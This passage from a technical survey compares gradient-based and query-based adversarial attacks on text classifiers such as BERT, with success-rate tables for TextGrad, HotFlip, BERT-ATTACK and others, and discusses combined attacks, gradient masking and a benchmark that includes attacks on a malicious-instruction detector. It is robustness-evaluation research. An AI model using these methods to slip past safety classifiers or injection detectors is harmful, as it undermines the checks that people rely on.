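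The last row shows the same problem in reverse. The model trained on TextGrad's examples keeps 50.6% accuracy under TextGrad but only 27.6% under BERT-ATTACK. A developer who tested it only with TextGrad would also have overestimated its robustness, because a gradient attack doesn't necessarily find the worst case.

Gradient attacks can help with training as well as testing. Hou and colleagues cut TextGrad from 20 steps to five so that it could generate examples during training. The resulting model averaged 41.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.2% for the one trained on TextFooler's examples, but it was less accurate on unaltered texts.

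Whether that is worthwhile depends on which attackers the developer expects. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defences against gradient attacks on intrusion detectors take a lot of resources and bring little benefit, because real intruders don't have the gradients. That argument is much weaker for a text classifier built on downloadable weights.

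## Which kind does more damage on equal terms?

A developer with the weights can run either kind of attack, and needs to know which one finds more errors when both get the same chance. A fair comparison holds five things fixed:

- *The candidate set.* An attack that can choose from more replacements has more ways to succeed.
- *The edit budget.* An attack that may change a quarter of the words will beat one that may change a tenth.
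- *The limits on meaning.* As Morris and colleagues found, tighter limits can wipe out most of an attack's successes.
- *The target model.* Both attacks need the same trained weights and the same test texts.
- *The computing effort.* Counting queries isn't enough, because a gradient attack also runs backward passes and may restart several times.

### Candidates can matter more than the search

Many published comparisons break at least one of these conditions. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that papers introducing a new search often change the candidates or the limits too, so readers can't tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or from looser rules. One paper they cite reported beating the genetic attack, but it applied no limit on meaning, while the genetic attack did.

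Yoo and colleagues ran each search method on the same three search spaces. Each space combines a source of replacement words with limits on their use. The sources were a set of synonym embeddings, WordNet, and HowNet, a knowledge base that describes words by basic units of meaning. These are some of the success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with no cap on queries.

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
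|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Greedy, words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 53.7% | 77.6% |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Switching from embeddings to HowNet raised the particle swarm's success rate by 49 percentage points, while switching search methods within the same search space never changed the success rate by more than 24 points. Even a random order with HowNet did far better than the best search method with embeddings.

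The attack in the second row uses gradients only to rank words, by the size of the gradient at each position. It then tests replacements with queries, as the other greedy attacks do. Ranking words by hiding each one in turn, which needs only queries, did at least as well in 12 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. On the sentence pairs of SNLI with HowNet, gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of texts, compared with 82.6% for a random order.

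Gradient ranking saved queries, because one backward pass scores every word. On Yelp with embeddings, it took 55 queries per successful attack, compared with 189 for deletion. But this experiment used gradients only to decide where to edit, while HotFlip and TextGrad also use them to choose the replacement.

### TextGrad against query attacks

Hou and colleagues made a broader comparison, in which they let most attacks change up to 25% of the words in each text and ran them against the same trained models. They also built a query attack called Greedy, which combines TextGrad's method of generating candidates with a greedy search based on word ranking. HotFlip also used TextGrad's method of generating candidates. The table shows success rates against BERT. RTE and QNLI are two more sets of sentence pairs.

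| Attack | Uses | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients | 56.07% | 54.44% | 45.51% | 48.07% | 49.27% |
| TextFooler | Queries | 82.84% | 74.82% | 59.55% | 53.55% | 59.43% |
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.70% | 93.37% | 68.20% | 63.52% | 70.28% |
| BBA | Queries | 85.96% | 82.86% | 60.67% | 60.31% | 74.70% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Queries | 86.44% | 88.77% | 64.61% | 63.86% | 62.41% |
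| BAE | Queries | 86.62% | 87.00% | 65.73% | 62.31% | 67.97% |
| Greedy | Queries | 87.79% | 88.17% | 60.67% | 67.95% | 60.35% |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.51% | 94.08% | 71.91% | 70.48% | 74.51% |

Comparing Greedy with TextGrad gives the cleanest evidence on gradients, because both use the same candidate method. TextGrad leads by 5.7 percentage points on SST-2. Hou and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa and ALBERT, which makes 15 comparisons across the five datasets. TextGrad did better in all 15, by 2.5 to 14.2 points, with a median of 5.7.

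HotFlip had access to gradients and used the same candidate method as Greedy, but trailed it by 32 points on SST-2. Against RoBERTa on the same dataset, HotFlip succeeded on 23.3% of texts and Greedy on 91.1%. Access to gradients therefore gives no advantage by itself, and how an attack used them mattered much more.

TextGrad's lead is also smaller than it looks, because TextGrad can restart on a difficult text. The query attacks were capped at 2,000 queries, but a greedy search on a short sentence runs out of replacements to try before it reaches the cap. For a 17-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, it needs at most 17 queries for the ranking and 850 for the replacements. Without restarts, TextGrad's lead over Greedy on SST-2 shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.5, and on QNLI Greedy leads by 67.95% to 65.26%.

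A more thorough query search might close the rest of the gap. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, beam search beat greedy ranking in all nine tests on BERT when both used the same search space. The median improvement over ranking by hidden words was 5.3 points, about the size of TextGrad's usual lead over Greedy, but those tests used different candidates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Running a beam search over TextGrad's candidates would show how much of its lead comes from gradients and how much a longer search could match, but Hou and colleagues didn't include one.

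Some of the differences work against TextGrad, which applies extra filters to its candidates and has to keep the text fluent as well as fool the model. Its limit on changes also counts tokens, while the others count words, so it can sometimes change less. Predictability to a language model is a common measure of fluency, and TextGrad's texts were more predictable than Greedy's on all five datasets with BERT. That measure favors TextGrad, though, because it picks its final text with GPT-2 and the evaluation used a larger model of the same family.

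The lead disappears on AG News with BERT, where BBA succeeded on 74.70% of texts and TextGrad on 74.51%. BBA takes its candidates from TextFooler's method, so this compares whole attacks rather than just their search methods. The BERT result is also an exception, since on the same dataset TextGrad beat BBA by 9 percentage points against RoBERTa and by almost 30 against ALBERT.

### How much the edit budget changes

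Hou and colleagues repeated the SST-2 test on BERT with different budgets.

| Budget | HotFlip | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE | Greedy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.26% | 14.56% | 19.40% | 20.11% | 18.04% | 31.56% |
| 10% | 27.48% | 42.69% | 43.99% | 53.60% | 49.23% | 56.78% |
| 15% | 39.80% | 62.79% | 72.35% | 70.46% | 68.46% | 77.73% |
| 20% | 49.65% | 75.41% | 84.85% | 81.31% | 80.84% | 88.74% |
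| 25% | 56.07% | 82.84% | 86.44% | 86.62% | 87.79% | 93.51% |
| 30% | 59.96% | 86.67% | 92.03% | 89.03% | 90.07% | 95.81% |

TextGrad has the highest success rate at every budget, but a small mismatch in budgets could hide or reverse its lead. Raising TextFooler's budget from 25% to 30% of words raises its success rate from 82.84% to 86.67%. BERT-ATTACK with a 30% budget beats TextGrad with a 20% budget, and those budgets differ by one or two words in a 17-word sentence.

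TextGrad's lead over the best query attack is largest in the 5% row, but that result calls for some caution. Five percent of 17 words is less than one word, so the results depend on how each program rounds. TextGrad's limit also applies only to the average across draws, so a single draw can exceed it unless a later check rejects that draw.

### Two versions of one attack

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) built white-box and black-box versions of the same attack in *TextBugger*. That should make the comparison easier, but they tested the two versions on different targets. The white-box version attacked three models they had trained themselves, while the black-box version attacked mostly commercial services, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

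| Texts | White-box: range | White-box: average | Black-box: range | Black-box: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 86.7–95.2% | 90.8% | 65.7–100% | 89.2% |
| MR reviews | 80.2–92.7% | 86.0% | 65.5–98.8% | 90.2% |
| Toxic comments | 82.5–94.8% | 89.9% | 58.2–82.1% | 66.1% |

On average, the white-box version succeeded more often on toxic comments and the black-box version more often on MR reviews, while the two were almost equal on IMDB. These averages are little evidence about the two kinds of access, because success rates differ more between services than they usually do between the two versions. On IMDB, for instance, the same black-box attack succeeded on every review it sent to Amazon and on 70.1% of those it sent to Google.

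Even on identical targets, this would be a narrow test, because white-box TextBugger uses gradients only to rank words. Both versions then try five kinds of edit on each word and keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most. The white-box experiments show again that how an attack uses gradients matters. An attack that moved embeddings along the gradient and then replaced each with the nearest real word succeeded on 25–41% of reviews, against 80–95% for TextBugger on the same models. TextBugger could also misspell words, so the gap isn't due to the search alone.

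Three of HotFlip's developers, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, extended the attack to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They tested a white-box and a black-box version on the same models, which translate French, German and Czech into English. Both versions could replace, insert, delete or swap characters. The white-box version chose edits by their estimated effect on the loss, and the black-box version chose them at random.

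In the simplest test, each attack made one edit to every word and only had to make the translation worse. The damage was measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Translations of the unaltered texts scored between 26 and 38, though they were produced with a slightly different decoding method. Averaged over the three languages and four types of edit, the white-box attack lowered the score to 4.9 and the random one to 5.7. Random edits did slightly more damage in two of the 12 cases, swaps in German and in Czech. When every word has been edited, the translation is so poor that choosing the edits well makes little difference.

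Gradients helped far more when the attacker wanted a particular error. In one example, the attack turned "Psychotherapeut" into "Psy6hothearpeiut", which changed the English translation from "therapist" to "psychopath". The researchers also measured how much it took to remove one chosen word from a translation.

| Source language | Characters changed: gradients | Characters changed: random | Queries: gradients | Queries: random |
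|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The two versions took similar amounts of time because the white-box attack also had to compute and sort gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks are significantly stronger, but they measured the advantage of gradients over chance. The random attacker doesn't use the model's output to choose its edits, so a score-based search could narrow the gap considerably.

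### The same attacks in the opposite order

Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO with GBDA and three query attacks on 1,000 texts per task. They report accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more damage. In MNLI, an attack could change either the first text of a pair (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

| Texts | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
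| AG News | 99.6% | 16.2% | 20.1% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | 98.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Yelp | 99.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| MNLI, premise | 94.7% | 94.7% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 94.7% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

MANGO did the most damage on AG News and on both versions of MNLI. On Yelp, all three query attacks did more damage than MANGO and stayed closer to the original meaning by two automatic measures. On IMDB, BAE beat MANGO by about one review in 1,000. TextFooler produced no adversarial examples on MNLI premises, so its result there can't be a fair measure of its strength.

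These attacks also stop at different points. A query attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, whereas MANGO and GBDA optimise for a set number of steps, with a loss that pushes the model to be wrong by a margin. This makes the model more confident in its wrong answers and the edits heavier. After MANGO's attack on AG News, BERT gave the correct label an average probability of 3.2%, compared with 41.1% after BAE's. Gaiński and Bałazy therefore argue that accuracy under attack is the fairest measure, since it counts all errors equally, however wide the margin, but this measure doesn't correct for the heavier edits.

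GBDA's developers had earlier compared it with the same three query attacks. Both groups attacked BERT on IMDB, but they found opposite rankings.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Gaiński and Bałazy |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| BAE | 24.0% | 0.2% |

BAE went from the weakest attack to the strongest, and GBDA from the strongest to the weakest. Different limits probably explain much of this. Gaiński and Bałazy lowered the minimum sentence similarity for the query attacks to 0.2, the lowest value any of them used, to give them as much freedom as gradient attacks that have no fixed threshold. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1,134 queries for TextFooler, the same number as in its original paper, so their TextFooler figures probably reflect its original, stricter settings. Gaiński and Bałazy also attacked texts from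 the training set, while Guo and colleagues used test texts.

These direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2023, and their targets are much smaller than current language models. The 2026 papers on LBA and *PivotAttack* include newer models, but the attacks they introduce use only labels, so their results can't show how much gradients would add.

### How many successes keep the original label?

An attack succeeds by these measures whenever the model changes its answer, even if the altered text would change a human reader's answer too. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences that TextGrad and BAE had both attacked successfully, and asked four people to label the sentiment of the altered versions. Their labels matched the original labels 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.75% of the time for BAE.

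Random guessing between positive and negative would match about half the time, so a figure below 50% suggests that many of the edits reversed the sentiment. If so, the model was right to change its answer in those cases. If the same rates held for all successful attacks, TextGrad's success rate on SST-2 would fall from 93.5% to about 41%, and BAE's from 86.6% to about 34%. The two human scores differ by only 15 of 400 judgments, too few to establish that TextGrad preserves meaning better.

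Other studies found much higher rates, with different texts, limits and judges.

| Attack | Texts | Share that people labelled as the original |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, both versions | IMDB reviews and toxic comments | 94.9% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues' query-saving attack | IMDB reviews | 94% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues' query-saving attack | MNLI | 91% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Yelp reviews | 84.7% |
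| BERT-ATTACK | MNLI | 75.6% |
| TextGrad | SST-2 | 43.5% |
| BAE | SST-2 | 39.75% |

The figures for BERT-ATTACK come from *SSCAE* (2024), which introduced a rival attack. Maheshwary and colleagues had three people judge each text. Length probably explains part of the spread. A 200-word IMDB review can still sound negative after losing a few important words, but four changes to a 17-word sentence may remove most of the original opinion. TextBugger also relies heavily on misspellings, which readers can usually still understand.

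The largest of these human studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which surveyed 378 people about nine query attacks on film and service reviews. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of altered ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of disagreement. The rates varied widely between attacks:

- *BAE and CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model:* 55.4% each.
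- *Particle swarm:* 63.5%.
- *BERT-ATTACK:* 71.1%.
- *PWWS:* 74.8%.
- *TextFooler:* 85.9%, which wasn't significantly different from unaltered text.

Particle swarm had the highest success rates in the Yelp tests by Yoo and colleagues, especially with HowNet, its usual source of candidate replacements. The survey suggests that some of this apparent strength comes from replacements that change the text's meaning. TextFooler looks weak in Hou and colleagues' table, but a larger share of its successes may be genuine.

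Readers also noticed the edits. Participants in the survey identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. Guo and colleagues gave people ten seconds to pick the altered text from a pair, and people chose correctly for 76.1% of GBDA's texts and 78.0% of BAE's. Guessing would give 50%. The edits from GBDA, the gradient attack, were therefore only slightly harder to spot, and this test measures how natural the texts look rather than whether they keep their label.

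The survey can't show whether gradient attacks produce more valid examples than query attacks, because all nine of its attacks use queries. It left out HotFlip, which didn't work with the newer BERT-based models in TextAttack. So the only direct comparison of labels between a gradient attack and a query attack here is Hou and colleagues' comparison on 100 sentences.

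## Does running both kinds break more texts?

The simplest way to combine gradient attacks and query attacks is to run each one separately and count a text as broken if any of them succeeds. This is called a union of attacks. A hybrid attack uses both gradients and queries in a single search.

A union of attacks always breaks at least as many texts as its best member, because every text that member breaks still counts. A higher success rate for the union is therefore unsurprising, and the more useful measure is how many texts the second attack breaks that the first one missed. The union is guaranteed to match its best member only if each attack keeps its full budget. If two attacks have to share 2,000 queries, the stronger one gets fewer than it would alone, and the pair can break fewer texts than the stronger attack would with all 2,000.

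### What average success rates can show

Against BERT on SST-2, TextFooler broke 82.84% of texts and HotFlip broke 56.07%. The success rate of their union is the sum of the two rates minus the share of texts that both attacks break. That share is unknown, so the union could be anywhere in a wide range:

- *Complete overlap:* if TextFooler also breaks every text that HotFlip breaks, the union stays at 82.84%.
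- *Least possible overlap:* the two rates add up to 138.91%, so both attacks must break at least 38.91% of texts. In that case, the union reaches 100%.
- *Independence:* if success with one attack says nothing about success with the other, both fail on 17.16% × 43.93% = 7.5% of texts, and the union is 92.5%.

The two attacks are unlikely to succeed independently because some texts are easier to break than others. Suppose half the texts are easy, and TextFooler breaks all of them while HotFlip breaks 90%. To match the published averages, TextFooler must break 65.68% of the hard half and HotFlip 22.14%. Even if their successes are independent within each half, together they break only 86.6% of all texts. HotFlip then adds 3.8 percentage points to TextFooler's average, instead of the 9.6 it would add if their successes were independent across all texts.

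To tell which of these cases is right, we need results for each text rather than published averages. *TCAB* comes close to providing them, because it links each successful attack to the original text. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, it was not uncommon for all twelve attacks to succeed on the same comment. On IMDB, it was rare for more than three attacks to succeed on the same review.

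The low overlap on IMDB is less informative than it looks because it partly reflects attacks that never ran on some reviews. The published counts imply that some attacks ran on about 14,000 reviews and others on 44,000, counting a review once for each of the three target models. The twelve attacks' success rates add up to 524%, so if every attack had run on every review, an average of about five would have succeeded per review.

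On Civil Comments, each attack ran on about 30,000 comments. DeepWordBug, which uses the model's confidence scores, broke 99% of them, so no gradient attack could have added more than one percentage point. A second attack could add more on Hatebase, another set of abusive comments, where TextFooler broke 83% and the gradient version of TextBugger broke 54%. Together, the two broke between 83% and 100%. Researchers could calculate the exact figure from the individual results if they also knew which texts each attack had tried, since the dataset contains only successes.

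### Different phrases and different traces

The 2017 attack by Liang and colleagues gives some early evidence of overlap between the two kinds. Its white-box version uses gradients to find influential phrases, while its black-box version replaces one word at a time with blank spaces and records how far the model's confidence falls. The model classified an entry about the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* as "film" with 95.5% confidence. Blanking out "television" lowered that to 53.3%, and blanking out "British" lowered it to 68.6%.

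About 80% of the phrases the two versions collected from the training texts were the same. In a set of product reviews, they shared seven of the top ten phrases for positive reviews and eight of the top ten for negative ones. Only the white-box version found "disappointed" and "terrible" in the product reviews, and only the black-box version found "beautiful" and "charming" in a set of film reviews. All four words worked in attacks, so Liang and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

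This overlap is between phrases, not broken texts, and an attacker who misses "terrible" may still break the same review with "useless". The black-box version could find every phrase that Liang and colleagues used in their published examples. It also kept only one word from each training text, while the white-box version could keep several phrases, so part of the 20% difference may come from that limit rather than from gradients.

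White-box and black-box attacks may also leave different traces in the target model. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, trained a simple classifier to tell which kind of attack had produced an altered text. The classifier used the average and spread of the numbers that the target model computes in each layer, and it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

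Only two of the eleven attacks in this study, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as white-box. The classifier may therefore have learned patterns specific to those two attacks rather than any general effect of gradients. Classifiers of this type were only 50–55% accurate on datasets they had not been trained on. Also, two attacks can leave different traces while breaking exactly the same texts.

### When one attack fails

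The case for running more than one attack is stronger when the target model has been trained to resist attacks. Hou and colleagues tested their attacks on six such versions of BERT. The table shows success rates against two of them, trained with FreeLB and ASCC. Both methods alter the embeddings of training texts in ways that raise the model's loss, and train the model to answer correctly anyway.

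| Attack | Uses | FreeLB, SST-2 | ASCC, SST-2 | ASCC, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients | 23.84% | 61.55% | 33.73% |
| GBDA | Gradients | 67.35% | 27.71% | 34.70% |
| TextGrad | Gradients | at least 89% | 92.00% | 67.46% |
| TextFooler | Queries | 71.99% | 83.46% | 49.41% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Queries | 79.45% | 83.33% | 55.88% |
| BBA | Queries | 83.61% | 91.69% | 52.35% |

HotFlip did badly against FreeLB, and GBDA did badly against ASCC, although GBDA broke 85.70% of SST-2 texts against ordinary BERT. A developer who tested the ASCC model only with GBDA would see a success rate of 27.71% and think the model resisted almost three-quarters of attacks. Adding TextFooler would raise that rate to at least 83.46%.

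TextGrad and GBDA both use gradients, but adding TextGrad would still raise the success rate to at least 92.00%. The developer needed a second attack, but it could be of the same kind. On SST-2, the best query attack, BBA, was almost as successful against ASCC as TextGrad. Adding BBA to TextGrad could therefore raise the success rate by zero to eight points, depending on which texts each attack broke.

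Gradient attacks can also miss weaknesses that query attacks find. For the model that Hou and colleagues trained on TextGrad's examples, adding BERT-ATTACK to TextGrad would lower the measured accuracy from 50.58% to 27.62% or less. For the model trained on TextFooler's examples, adding TextGrad to BAE, the strongest single query attack, would lower it from 19.82% to 16.03% or less.

### Gradient masking

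Gradient masking is one possible reason for a gradient attack to fail on a model that is still vulnerable. A masked model makes errors on slightly altered inputs, but its gradients do not lead the attacker to them. This can happen through simple rounding. With two labels, the gradient of the usual log loss is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla(z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}})$$

where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label and each *z* is a raw score. If the raw scores are 3 and 1, *p* is 88.1% and the factor 1 − *p* is 0.119. Multiplying every raw score by 100 doesn't change the model's answer to any input, but it shrinks that factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary precision rounds to zero. The attacker then gets no direction at all from a model that is exactly as easy to fool as before.

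Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published image classifier whose gradient was nearly all zeros. A gradient attack using the log loss reduced the classifier's accuracy to 79.67%, while a set of four different attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

An attack that never computes gradients can get around masking. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that masking doesn't affect *Square Attack*, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. Attackers can also make adversarial examples on a surrogate model and transfer them to the masked one. But masking still affects some query attacks. In the rounding example, an attack that reads confidence scores would get 100% before and after most edits.

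Masking might explain why GBDA did so badly against ASCC, but the results don't establish it. Rounding of this kind is an unlikely cause, because GBDA uses the gap between raw scores instead of the log loss. Other attacks could also still use the model's gradients. TextGrad broke 92.00% of SST-2 texts, and HotFlip did slightly better than it had against ordinary BERT.

GBDA computes gradients on blends of tokens, whereas TextGrad computes them on real ones. ASCC trains the model on altered embeddings, which may have made the gradients of blends misleading, or made the model truly resistant to blends but not to real words. GBDA also penalizes changes in meaning but sets no fixed limit on edits, and Hou and colleagues gave that penalty the same weight throughout their SST-2 experiments. A weight that suited ordinary BERT may have kept GBDA from changing enough words against ASCC.

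Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to lower the penalty and see whether GBDA recovers. The other is to make GBDA's examples on ordinary BERT and try them on the ASCC model. If they succeed more often than examples made with the ASCC model's own gradients, those gradients are probably misleading.

### A mixed union for images

Researchers who work on images have a standard test that combines both kinds of attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has three white-box members and one black-box member, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds:

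- Two members are improved versions of projected gradient descent, each with a different loss.
- The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- The fourth is Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

One of the two losses is designed to withstand the rescaling described above. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{best other}}}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

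If the correct label has a raw score of 3 and the other two labels have 1 and 0, the fraction is 2/3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the fraction, so the gradient doesn't vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong labels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models whose output has no random component. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. AutoAttack became widely used. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defended models under AutoAttack.

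The published results also put an upper limit on how much Square Attack, the black-box attack, adds. The table shows accuracy under attack for five models, identified by their developers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The last column gives the limit, which is the gap between the best white-box attack and all four attacks together. Square Attack may have added less than this, because the three white-box attacks can also break different images from one another.

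| Images and model | Best white-box attack | Square Attack | All four | Most that Square can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 0.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 0.24 points |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 13.84 points |
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 2.07 points |
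| MNIST, Jang and colleagues | 93.56% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 5.57 points |

For most models, the black-box attack adds almost nothing. Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 models with a limit on the change to each pixel. Across these models, the median of this upper bound is 0.05 points, and the bound is above one point for only five. For five other CIFAR-10 models, tested with a limit on the total size of the change, the bound is zero.

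The exceptions are large enough to justify running the extra attack. Square Attack cut the accuracy of the model by Xiao's group from 79.28% to 20.44%, while FAB broke no images. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks. Against the model by Jang's group, the three white-box attacks together broke only one image in 10,000 that Square Attack had missed.

But some of the largest gains came from combining white-box attacks with each other. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under projected gradient descent with the log loss, but 0.00% with the new loss. Both attacks had full access to the model, so access doesn't explain the difference.

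Adding black-box attacks to white-box ones might help more on text than on images. Square Attack is clearly weaker than the best white-box attack on most CIFAR-10 models, whereas on text the best query attacks are often only a few points behind TextGrad. When two attacks are about equally strong, each is more likely to break texts that the other misses, but the image results can't show whether this happens on text.

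### Unions of attacks on text

Several studies run more than one attack on the same text model, but they don't measure what a gradient attack adds to a query attack. *WADBERT* tests its detector of malicious web requests with four query attacks and one that ranks words by gradient. The detector was less robust to the gradient attack, but comparing the attacks one by one doesn't show how many requests only that attack broke.

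*OASIS* comes closer to AutoAttack's design. It chooses three attacks from a pool of seven and runs them one after another on each text until one succeeds within the limits on how much the wording and meaning can change. Each attack starts from the original text with whatever queries are left. The order matters, so there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. *OASIS* uses a genetic algorithm to choose one, with 100 film reviews as the test texts and BERT as the target, and then runs that sequence on other texts and models.

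The most successful attacks often break the same texts, so adding a weaker attack can help more than adding another strong one if it breaks some of the texts that are left. The chosen sequence outperformed the single attacks under the same query budget, so variety helped more than sharing the queries hurt. But all seven attacks in the pool use only the model's predicted label, so the result doesn't show whether adding attacks that use gradients would help.

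The most detailed recent figures come from *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for decision models, which take an instruction and a set of options and return a choice or a score rather than written text. Lan and colleagues attacked one such model, Jev, with eight ways of editing text, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler, the particle swarm attack and Charmer, a character-level attack. They counted a sample as broken if any attack succeeded.

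To check whether each altered text kept its original answer, they also required two other language models to answer it correctly without seeing that answer. In the table, "checked" rates count only successes that passed this test. Charmer was the best single attack on all four datasets. MMLU contains knowledge questions, and PromptShield tests whether a model can detect malicious instructions.

| Texts | Samples | Charmer, unchecked | All attacks, unchecked | Charmer, checked | All attacks, checked |
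|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98 | 94.9% | 96.9% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| MMLU | 204 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 28.4% | 52.0% |
| PromptShield | 89 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 56.2% | 68.5% |
| SMS spam | 97 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 50.5% | 54.6% |

Without the check, the other attacks add between zero and 4.4 points, because Charmer alone breaks nearly everything. With the check, they add between 4.1 and 23.6. Most of that gain comes from samples that Charmer had broken with an edit that failed the check. For example, the other attacks broke no spam message that Charmer had missed, but they found passing edits for four messages where Charmer's edit had failed. Combining attacks can therefore be useful even when it hardly raises the unchecked success rate, because each text gets several chances to yield a valid adversarial example.

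Part of the gain may come from more searching. Charmer used an average of 5,756 queries per sample, and all eight attacks together used about 8,281, or 44% more. Charmer might have found some of the same examples with the extra queries. Random variation in Jev's answers is a smaller concern. When Lan and colleagues sent each unchanged request eight times, no more than 2.1% of samples in any of these four datasets got even one wrong answer.

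None of the text attacks in *DecisionRobust* uses gradients. Those that adapt to the model use its probabilities or scores. Lan and colleagues used gradients only to attack images, and they computed those gradients on surrogate models. The table therefore measures the benefit of running varied attacks, not of combining black-box and white-box access.

To test whether combining white-box and black-box attacks helps, an experiment would have to compare a mixed pair, such as TextGrad and BERT-ATTACK, with a white-box pair, such as TextGrad and MANGO, and a black-box pair, such as BERT-ATTACK and BAE. All the attacks would need the same texts, candidates, limits and computing budget. If the mixed pair broke no more texts than the better of the other two pairs, there would be no evidence that combining gradients and queries helps more than running any two different attacks.

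## Does one attack that uses both do more damage?

A union of attacks can only break texts that at least one of its attacks breaks alone. A hybrid attack can break texts that neither method breaks alone, because one method can build on edits that the other found. But it can also do worse than the better of the two methods.

Some hybrids use gradients to choose which edits to test. Others prepare a text on a surrogate model before querying the target, or combine edits from two complete attacks in the same text. Each design may succeed on more texts, or it may only need fewer queries or less computation to succeed on the same ones.

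### Testing only the edits that gradients favour

HotFlip's estimate of an edit's effect is fast but sometimes wrong, and getting the exact effect requires the slower step of running the model on the edited text. Roth and colleagues describe a compromise that Wallace and colleagues used in 2020 against translation systems. The attack scores every possible edit with the gradient, keeps a shortlist of the highest scores, and runs the model on each to find which one raises the loss most. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made the German translation give the temperature as 22°C.

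For a 20-word text with 50 candidate replacements per word, testing every replacement takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 forward passes. An attack that shortlists ten replacements needs one forward and one backward pass to score all 1,000, then ten more forward passes to test the shortlist. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the total equals about 13 forward passes, or about 1/77 of the work.

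At any single step, the shortlist can beat the gradient alone but not the full test, which always finds the best replacement. In the earlier example with two candidates, checking both would show that "clumsy" leaves the loss unchanged, so the attack would choose "unpolished". The attacker could also use the saved passes for a wider search. A thousand passes are enough to extend eight partly edited texts for nine rounds, which might break more texts than testing every replacement once. Both the shortlist and the wider search require the target's weights, so the attacker runs the checks on their own copy of the model.

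*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured what the checks add by comparing ordinary HotFlip with HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to discard unpromising character flips and runs the model on the rest. Both attacked a toxic-comment classifier that reads text one character at a time. The table shows how many flips each attack needed to change the model's answer. The third column leaves out the about 15% of comments that consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which take many flips.

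| Attack | Average flips | Average flips, other 85% | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, keeping five texts | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, keeping ten texts | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.0 |
| HotFlip+, keeping three texts | 3.2 | 1.66 | 5.6 |

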